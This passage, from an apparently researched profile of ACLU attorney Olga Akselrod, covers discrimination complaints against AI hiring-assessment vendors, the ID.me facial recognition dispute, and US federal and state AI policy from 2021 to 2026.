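The ACLU concedes that the effect on hiring depends on the pass mark and on what else the employer considers. The gap for Black test-takers on gridChallenge is almost the same as in the hypothetical test described earlier, so gridChallenge would fail the four-fifths rule if half of white test-takers passed, but not if 90% did.

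The ACLU reports in a footnote that, in one sample, Black test-takers scored 1.21 standard deviations below white test-takers on switchChallenge, an Aon test of logical reasoning. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in each group, even a pass mark that 90% of white test-takers reached would exclude nearly half of Black test-takers, making their pass rate 0.59 times the white rate. That is hard to reconcile with an unqualified promise of "no adverse impact".

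A racial gap does not make a test unlawful if the test is job-related and necessary. The ACLU doubts that gridChallenge would qualify. Aon's documentation compares scores with job performance only for GAME, the older test from which Aon developed gridChallenge. The ACLU also cites 2022 research that found psychologists had substantially overestimated how well cognitive tests predict job performance. It takes no position on whether Aon's other work on validity is sufficient.

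Akselrod told Legal Dive that Aon's tests are far too likely to reject applicants because of their race or a disability rather than their ability to do the work. Aon replied that its design follows industry best practice and legal, professional and EEOC guidelines, and that clients use the assessments alongside other screenings and reviews. But Aon also recommends using gridChallenge early, to remove applicants before anyone reads their CVs. Applicants who fail at that point never reach the other reviews, which could have made a low score less decisive. Aon did not explain the racial gaps in its own data in its reply.

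### Jones v. MarketStar and Aon

Before going to the FTC, the ACLU filed EEOC charges against Aon and an employer on behalf of its client, whom it described as a biracial autistic applicant. The ACLU's *Model Card for gridChallenge Cognitive Assessment* (2024) and its companion summaries don't name the employer but describe it as a mid-sized US company that used gridChallenge together with ADEPT-15.

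A lawsuit filed in federal court in Illinois on 3 December 2025 fits that description. Dustin Jones, a biracial man with autism, is suing Aon and MarketStar, a Utah company that runs sales teams for other businesses. He had filed an EEOC charge on 30 November 2023. He is very probably the ACLU's client, but the ACLU does not represent him in court. Winston Cooks, a firm in Birmingham, Alabama, represents him there, and its *Class Action Complaint* (2025) sets out his case.

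The EEOC dismissed the charge and told Jones he could sue within 90 days. If he met that deadline, he received the notice in September 2025 or later, around the time the agency planned to finish closing its disparate impact charges. The lawsuit does not include the EEOC's reason for the dismissal, so that plan may or may not explain it.

Jones applied to MarketStar for a sales engineer job in February 2023 and took both tests six days later. He alleges that MarketStar automatically rejects or downgrades people with low scores, often before anyone reads their CVs. However, he interviewed with a recruiter, a director and two sales engineers, and says the interviews went well. He then heard nothing more. This doesn't fit with an automatic rejection, and his lawyers can so far say only that they believe the scores affected the final decision.

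The lawyers' evidence of racial disparities comes from two samples. Among about 8,000 people who took GAME in 2016, Black test-takers scored about half a standard deviation below white test-takers. The gap was about the same among 350 people who took gridChallenge in 2018. The GAME sample is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain its result, and the lawyers rely on the similarity between the two tests to strengthen their case against gridChallenge. But the ACLU had told the FTC that the tests differ too much for studies of GAME to prove that gridChallenge predicts job performance.

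The lawyers also misapply the four-fifths rule. They say the average score of Black test-takers was less than four-fifths of the highest group's average, but the rule compares selection rates. A ratio of average scores depends on where the scale starts. Suppose two groups average 38 and 50 points, a ratio of 0.76. If the vendor adds 50 points to everyone's score, the averages become 88 and 100 and the ratio rises to 0.88, although an employer that raises its pass mark by 50 would select the same people. The gap of half a standard deviation is real evidence, but Jones needs MarketStar's pass rates to show how the gap affected applicants.

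### Intuit and HireVue

On 19 March 2025 the ACLU and three partners filed charges against the software company Intuit and the video interview vendor HireVue. Public Justice's *Complaint Filed Against Intuit and HireVue Over Biased AI Hiring Technology* (2025) says the charges rely on Colorado's anti-discrimination law and two federal laws, Title VII and the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA). Akselrod does not appear to have spoken publicly about the charges.

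The client is a deaf Indigenous woman who worked in customer service at Intuit and applied for a promotion. She had to interview on HireVue's platform, where some spoken parts allegedly had no subtitles. According to HR Dive, she asked for captions written by a person to help her follow the questions and instructions. Law and the Workplace's *Another Legal Challenge to an AI Interviewing Tool* (2025) reports that Intuit allegedly refused. She did not get the promotion, and automated feedback allegedly advised her to practise active listening.

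The disability claim doesn't require statistics. If Intuit refused captions that she needed and could reasonably have had, it could have broken the law regardless of how the software scored other deaf people. The claim that the software works worse for Indigenous speakers does need evidence of how it performs, and her lawyers make that claim on belief, without results from the tool.

### Medical tests before a job offer

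The most recent complaint also does not need statistics. On 6 October 2026 the ACLU and its Northern California affiliate asked the California Civil Rights Department to investigate Criteria Corporation, another vendor of hiring assessments. The complaint focuses on Emotify, which Criteria sells as a test of emotional intelligence. Applicants match facial expressions to descriptions of emotions. ACLU (2026) says this task closely mirrors clinical tests for autism and related conditions.

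The ADA and California's Fair Employment and Housing Act forbid employers to ask about disabilities or require medical examinations before making a conditional job offer. Until then, an employer may ask only whether an applicant can do the work. Akselrod argues that because the test is so close to a diagnostic tool, using it early in hiring is "patently unlawful".

If she is right, an employer breaks the law by giving applicants Emotify, just as it would by asking all of them about their diagnoses. Nobody has to show that autistic applicants fail the test more often, which is hard to show because employers seldom know which applicants are autistic and so can't compare pass rates. The argument would also still hold if the courts abolished disparate impact.

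It is hard to decide when a test becomes a medical one. Criteria could argue that some jobs, such as those in customer service, require skill at reading emotions, and that Emotify measures this skill without diagnosing anyone. The ACLU would answer that the test is likely to reveal a disability whatever its purpose. In its announcement, the ACLU is more cautious than Akselrod, saying that using Emotify "could violate" the law and that the test "likely" counts as a disability-related inquiry or an examination.

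The ACLU had already made this argument about ADEPT-15 in a footnote to the Aon complaint, and Jones's lawyers make it a separate claim in his lawsuit. The argument is harder to apply to ADEPT-15 than to a test made up of faces, because ADEPT-15 asks about many traits with no close link to a diagnosis.

### Whether vendors are liable

Mimbela and Akselrod say employers are responsible for the tests they use even if a vendor designs and runs them. They want vendors to be liable too, which would have a large effect because one vendor may supply the same test to thousands of employers.

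US employment law covers employers, their agents and employment agencies, and a software company is not obviously any of these. In Derek Mobley's case against Workday, the judge accepted in 2024 that a vendor could be liable as an agent if employers had handed it the task of screening applicants. Jones's lawyers argue that Aon is liable as an agent too, and that it is also an employment agency or an indirect employer.

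In June 2026 the judge in Mobley's case let claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. About 15,000 people have joined the age part of the case. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Workday asked the court in November to break up this group. If Workday succeeds, each person would have to sue separately, which many probably could not afford. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027. The court has not yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

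### The results so far

None of the hiring complaints described here is known to have led to a finding of discrimination, a settlement or a product change. The EEOC dismissed Jones's charge, and there appears to be no published ruling in his lawsuit. The FTC has announced no action against Aon in the two and a half years since the complaint, and neither Colorado nor the EEOC has announced a result in the Intuit and HireVue case. The complaint against Criteria is only two months old. Agencies often investigate in private, so an inquiry could be under way. Still, the ACLU's earlier charges against Facebook led to a settlement and changes to its advertising tools within about a year.

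Some time after the EEOC charges, Aon disabled the web page where the ACLU had found the technical documentation for ADEPT-15 and gridChallenge. The ACLU doesn't say why. It had kept copies, and its published summaries preserve some of the details, but outsiders will find it harder to check later versions of the tests.

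## What has she asked the federal government to do about AI?

On 13 July 2021, the day Akselrod published her essay on AI and inequality, the ACLU and 26 other organisations sent the White House a letter, *Centering Civil Rights in Artificial Intelligence and Technology Policy* (2021). Akselrod was one of its two contacts. The groups complained that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) was neglecting racial equity in its AI work, although President Biden had promised to pursue it across the government. Guidance from President Trump's first term, still in force, put innovation and growth ahead of protection against bias. A new federal task force on AI research had no member whose work focused on civil rights or algorithmic bias.

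The groups asked OSTP to help agencies find out how their own technology policies hold people of colour back. They also asked for seats on official advisory bodies for civil rights groups and affected communities, and for federal money for research on preventing discrimination.

In a memo attached to the letter, the ACLU and seven other groups made more specific requests about hiring. The EEOC had reported in January 2021 that it had not acted on any complaints about new hiring technology. Because applicants rarely know enough to complain, the groups asked the agency to open investigations itself and to use its legal power to study the tools. They also asked federal agencies to update the Uniform Guidelines on hiring tests because the guidelines don't cover discrimination based on disability or age. The EEOC now plans to rescind the guidelines.

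### Facial recognition for public services

Akselrod's next request concerned the government's own use of facial recognition. In early 2022, the Internal Revenue Service began requiring people who wanted an online account to prove their identity through a private company, ID.me. At least 27 states had already used ID.me to verify the identities of people claiming unemployment benefits. Akselrod and Jay Stanley, an ACLU policy analyst, objected in *Three Key Problems with the Government's Use of a Flawed Facial Recognition Service* (2022).

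An ID.me user uploads an identity document and takes a selfie, and software compares the two faces. Anyone the software fails to verify must join a video call, and users reported waiting for hours and losing their place when the connection dropped. Stanley and Akselrod point out that Black, Latino, Indigenous and rural households are less likely to have reliable broadband. They also argue that a private company has little reason to improve its service when its users are not the ones paying for it.

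They also objected to the facial recognition. ID.me had said for months that it only compared a selfie with the photo on the same person's document. It then admitted that it also searched for the selfie among many other faces, which is much more likely to produce errors. If software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons, a check against one photo will almost never produce a false match, but a search of ten million faces will produce about ten.

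ID.me says it uses these searches only to prevent fraud and sends the people it flags to a human agent, according to Biometric Update's *ITIF, former DHS exec push back on criticisms of facial recognition use*. The human check makes a false match less serious, but an innocent person still has to wait for a video call. The company had promoted the search to states as "Duplicate Face Detection". Akselrod told CyberScoop that ID.me's description of the product never called it facial recognition.

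Stanley and Akselrod asked the IRS and the states to drop ID.me and let people prove their identity offline. They said no agency should use biometric technology unless regular independent audits under real conditions find it accurate, accessible and free of bias. They also wanted the federal government to stop funding state systems that lack such audits. Akselrod later took a stricter position when the ACLU sued New York State for records on its identity checks, saying in an ACLU statement that people should "never be required" to undergo facial recognition to get critical government services. That would rule out compulsory use even if the tool had passed an audit.

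States were using the checks to try to stop fraudulent unemployment claims. In CNN Business' *Want your unemployment benefits*, Akselrod questioned whether they could do that with a more accessible process that did not rely on biased technology.

The IRS soon announced that it would stop using ID.me. On 14 February a group of organisations welcomed the decision in *A Call To Federal and State Agencies To End the Use of ID.me* (2022) and asked other agencies to follow. The organisations credited privacy experts, lawmakers and the public, so the essay was at most one influence among many.

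### Requests to the EEOC

In January 2023, ReNika Moore, director of the ACLU's Racial Justice Program, testified to the EEOC about automated hiring. She thanked Akselrod and Gerchick for helping prepare her testimony. A week later, the ACLU attached the testimony to a *Comment on Draft Strategic Enforcement Plan* (2023), which lists Moore and Akselrod as contacts.

The ACLU asked the EEOC to explain how the laws on race, sex and age discrimination apply to these tools, and to set detailed standards for audits. It repeated the 2021 requests for proactive investigations and technical studies. It also asked for guidance on when a vendor is directly liable.

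Moore's testimony contains better evidence that AI makes hiring worse than Akselrod's 2021 essay does. Moore said that few controlled studies compare automated hiring with human hiring, but she cited one from 2022 in which a typical AI tool selected 50% fewer Black applicants than people did. One study can't establish whether the many different tools on the market make hiring worse. Moore also cited an experiment with more than 80,000 fictitious applications, which found that large employers were less likely to advance applicants with traditionally Black names, so human hiring was not fair either.

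That May, the EEOC published guidance that met part of the first request. It explained Title VII but did not settle when vendors are liable, which is still in dispute in the Workday case. In August, Akselrod and Venzke called the agency's work "initial steps" and asked for standards on impact assessments and notice, and for action against employers that break the law.

### The Blueprint and Biden's executive order

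OSTP published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022. It sets out five principles. Automated systems should be safe and effective, should not discriminate, and should protect people's data. People should know when a system is being used and why it reached its result, and they should be able to opt out and deal with a person instead. The Blueprint covers government and business but is not binding.

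Moore welcomed it in an ACLU statement and asked the administration to turn the principles into enforceable rules. She said there should be "no loopholes or carve-outs", including for police and national security agencies.

The ACLU pressed the point in an August 2023 letter to Vice President Kamala Harris, *Centering Equity, Safety, and Non-Discrimination in an Executive Order on AI*. Its national political director signed the letter, and Akselrod and Venzke were the contacts. The ACLU wanted Biden to make the principles binding on federal agencies, including intelligence agencies, and on state programmes that receive federal money. It also wanted every agency with civil rights powers to plan how to use them against discriminatory AI. Other groups soon made a similar demand. They wanted agencies to implement the Blueprint fully within a year, according to Axios' *Biden pressured to make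 AI Bill of Rights binding policy* (2023).

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 30 October 2023. It required large AI developers and cloud providers to share safety tests and other critical information with the government (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024). It also told agencies to set testing standards and to act on civil rights, cybersecurity and other matters. But an executive order can't create a new anti-discrimination law for employers or landlords, so the Blueprint remained voluntary for them.

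### Rules for the government's own AI

In March 2024, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued M-24-10, guidance that set binding rules for federal agencies. A coalition that included the ACLU later described the guidance's requirements in *Executive Order 14179 of January 23, 2025, and Memorandum M-24-10* (2025).

Under the guidance, an agency that wanted to use software to flag benefit claims as possible fraud first had to weigh the expected benefits against the risks, and drop the plan if the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh them. It had to test the software in conditions close to real use and get an independent review. It then had to keep monitoring the software, and stop using it if the risks became unacceptable and the agency couldn't reduce them. If the software led to the denial of a claim, the agency had to tell the claimant and explain how to appeal. The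 guidance also provided for human review and opt-outs.

These rules applied to AI that affects people's rights or safety, which OMB presumed to include tools for hiring, tenant screening and child welfare decisions. In its *Request for Comments* (2023) on the draft, the ACLU praised OMB for covering even software that only influences a decision. New York City's Local Law 144 is much narrower.

The ACLU's main objection was to the exemptions for national security systems and intelligence agencies. These agencies use AI to help decide whom to watch, put on a watchlist and even target with weapons. In its draft, OMB said that other policies already governed such uses. The ACLU replied that those policies were mostly general principles, and that a Defense Department toolkit for responsible AI was voluntary. It accepted that an agency might need different rules for a particular use, if security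 strictly required them and someone oversaw the exception. That is a reasonable compromise, because an agency should test a surveillance tool even when secrecy justifies keeping it off a public list.

The ACLU also feared that exceptions for "sensitive law enforcement" information would hide some of the most harmful systems. By December 2023 it knew of at least six Black people whom police had wrongly arrested after relying on a false facial recognition match. Immigration and Customs Enforcement had used an algorithm since 2012 to help decide whether to detain people, and researchers found that it came to recommend detention in nearly all cases.

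The final guidance kept the exemptions. In an ACLU statement, Venzke called it "an important step, but only a step." The ACLU also noted that the rules still did not cover state agencies, even when they spent federal money. The Brennan Center (2024), a law and policy institute, objected that agencies could waive the safeguards without external review.

The ACLU had also asked for notice before an agency uses AI on someone, because a disabled applicant who learns about a test only after failing it can no longer ask for a different one. M-24-10 required individual notice only after an adverse decision.

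Akselrod does not appear to have commented publicly on the Blueprint, the executive order or M-24-10 when they came out.

### Three kinds of legislation

None of these measures required private employers to test their software or notify applicants. In their August 2023 essay, Akselrod and Venzke describe three kinds of bill that could do so.

Transparency bills would make employers tell people that AI helped decide whether to hire them, what data it used and how it reached its result.

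Other bills would require companies to assess a tool's effects on privacy and discrimination. Akselrod and Venzke concede that these bills may lack an enforcement mechanism, but they think an assessment would still force companies to take precautions before using a tool. New York City's experience gives some reason to doubt this, since few of the employers that students checked there had published an audit.

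The remaining bills would add new duties not to discriminate, and some would ban the riskiest tools. The essay's example is the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a 2022 bill that Congress did not pass. It would have prohibited discriminatory uses of data, including in AI.

Akselrod and Venzke see the three approaches as complementary. That seems right, because a rejected applicant generally needs both notice that software assessed her and a legal claim before she can challenge the decision.

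### Trump's repeal

President Trump revoked executive order 14110 on his first day back in office. Three days later he signed executive order 14179, which described existing AI policies as barriers to American innovation and directed OMB to rewrite its guidance. In a February 2025 essay, Akselrod and Venzke accused him of removing anything that might slow AI down.

They describe Biden's measures as modest and sensible. Testing shows whether a tool complies with civil rights law, whether it works, and whether it wastes money. This is a good answer to the claim that safeguards obstruct innovation, though it doesn't address the cost of testing.

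In the essay, Akselrod and Venzke wrote that Trump was "set to completely roll back" Biden's protections. They predicted that AI would spread faster and that more people would lose jobs and benefits because of unfair or mistaken decisions. They also feared that an order telling agencies to "integrate modern technology" into federal hiring was a veiled reference to video games and automated interviews, but the phrase is too vague to show that.

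In March the ACLU and 12 other groups, with Venzke as their contact, asked OMB to keep the main parts of M-24-10. They argued that two federal laws required some of the safeguards, and that Trump had introduced forerunners of others in his first term. They cited his administration's 2020 guidance as a precedent, although the 2021 coalition, which also included the ACLU, had called that guidance's approach "unacceptable". The groups were probably choosing arguments that the new administration might accept.

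OMB released its new guidance in April 2025. The administration said American leadership in AI depends on public trust, and it kept more of the existing protections than Akselrod and Venzke had expected. According to an ACLU statement, agencies still have to test AI before using it, assess its impact, monitor it and stop using it if it is not safe or fair enough. The guidance also kept human oversight and appeals.

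But agencies no longer have to tell people expressly that AI led to a decision against them. This weakens the right to appeal, because a claimant who doesn't know that software flagged her as a fraud may not know what to challenge.

### Pressure on the states

The administration addressed state AI laws in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race". It argued that the United States is competing for global leadership in AI and that heavy regulation would hold the country back. The plan proposed withholding federal AI funding from states with burdensome rules, but said the federal government should not interfere with prudent ones.

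Venzke replied in an ACLU statement that the president was acting without authority from Congress. The Senate had just voted 99–1 to remove limits on state AI laws from a major bill. He also objected to a plan to delete references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the federal AI Risk Management Framework, and warned that developers might stop considering discrimination. The framework is voluntary, so developers may still test for bias, but with less official encouragement.

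In December, Trump signed an order targeting state AI laws. Its stated aim, quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Trump Administration Takes Aim at AI Accountability Laws* (2025), is a "minimally burdensome national policy framework". The order threatens to withhold federal broadband funding from states that keep laws the administration opposes.

The order singles out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination and says it may force AI models to "produce false results" to avoid differences between groups. Leah Frazier of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law disputes this in *How Trump's AI Executive Order Gets It Wrong on Civil Rights* (2025). She argues that a prediction that a tenant will default is neither true nor false when the model makes it, and that Colorado's law does not require anyone to alter a result. The law requires companies to take reasonable care against foreseeable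 discrimination, to tell people about automated decisions and to let them appeal. It therefore has elements of all three kinds of bill that Akselrod and Venzke described.

Frazier is right about the text of the law, but the administration's worry has some basis. A company that fears a lawsuit may give up some predictive accuracy to narrow a gap, as Relman Colfax wanted Upstart to do.

The order also asks the FTC to explain when state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs" conflict with the federal ban on deceptive business practices. The ACLU uses the same ban for the opposite purpose in its complaint against Aon.

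An executive order can't repeal a state law, and several states have recently strengthened theirs. As of late 2026, Akselrod and Venzke have been right about the direction of federal policy but too pessimistic about the rules for agencies' own AI. They did not foresee executive order 14281 on disparate impact or the campaign against state laws. Their prediction that more people would lose jobs and benefits is hard to check, partly because agencies no longer have to notify the people affected. Akselrod does not appear to have commented publicly on the April guidance, the Action Plan or the December order.

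In her latest dispute with the federal government, in September 2026, she spoke for researchers who are suing the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research. They say it uses 235 keywords, including "equity", to find and block grants that express views it dislikes. The case is about free speech and health research, not AI, but it shows how far federal policy has moved since 2021, when the ACLU and its partners were asking for more research on discrimination.

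### Present harms and extinction risk

Akselrod's essays focus on harms that AI already causes. In 2023 she and Venzke wrote that companies and agencies were using automated tools in housing, education and policing long before ChatGPT made the dangers of AI a popular subject, and they called the tools an "immediate threat". In a letter to Harris that year, the ACLU also asked the White House to address "harms that are occurring now".

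Some of her allies had gone further in *Recommendations to the Interagency Policy Committee on AI and Equity* (2022), a memo that does not name Akselrod. In it, a working group of civil rights and technology organisations asked the White House to avoid "excessively theoretical discussion", particularly about general-purpose AI. They said the most consequential tools are often old, such as the credit scores that lenders have used since the 1980s.

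In her 2025 essay, Akselrod gives both civil rights and safety as reasons for safeguards, but her examples are people who lose jobs, loans, benefits or their freedom. She doesn't mention the safety tests that Biden's order required of large developers. She doesn't discuss human extinction in any of her three essays on AI policy, from 2021, 2023 and 2025, and does not appear to have taken a public position on it.

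Others argued fiercely in 2023 about whether to focus on AI's future risks or its present harms. That May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Critics such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argued that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from people whom AI is already harming. They also argued that it suits the companies, because it presents them as guardians against a future danger when they should be answering for their current products.

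Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, replied that societies can manage several risks at once, and that it would be reckless to ignore either present or future harms. The same measures can often address both. Independent testing before release can check for racial bias and dangerous capabilities, and a duty to report failures helps with either. Biden's order is some evidence for his reply, since it covered both civil rights and the safety of the most powerful models. But it doesn't show that officials gave each a fair share of their time and money, which was the critics' concern.
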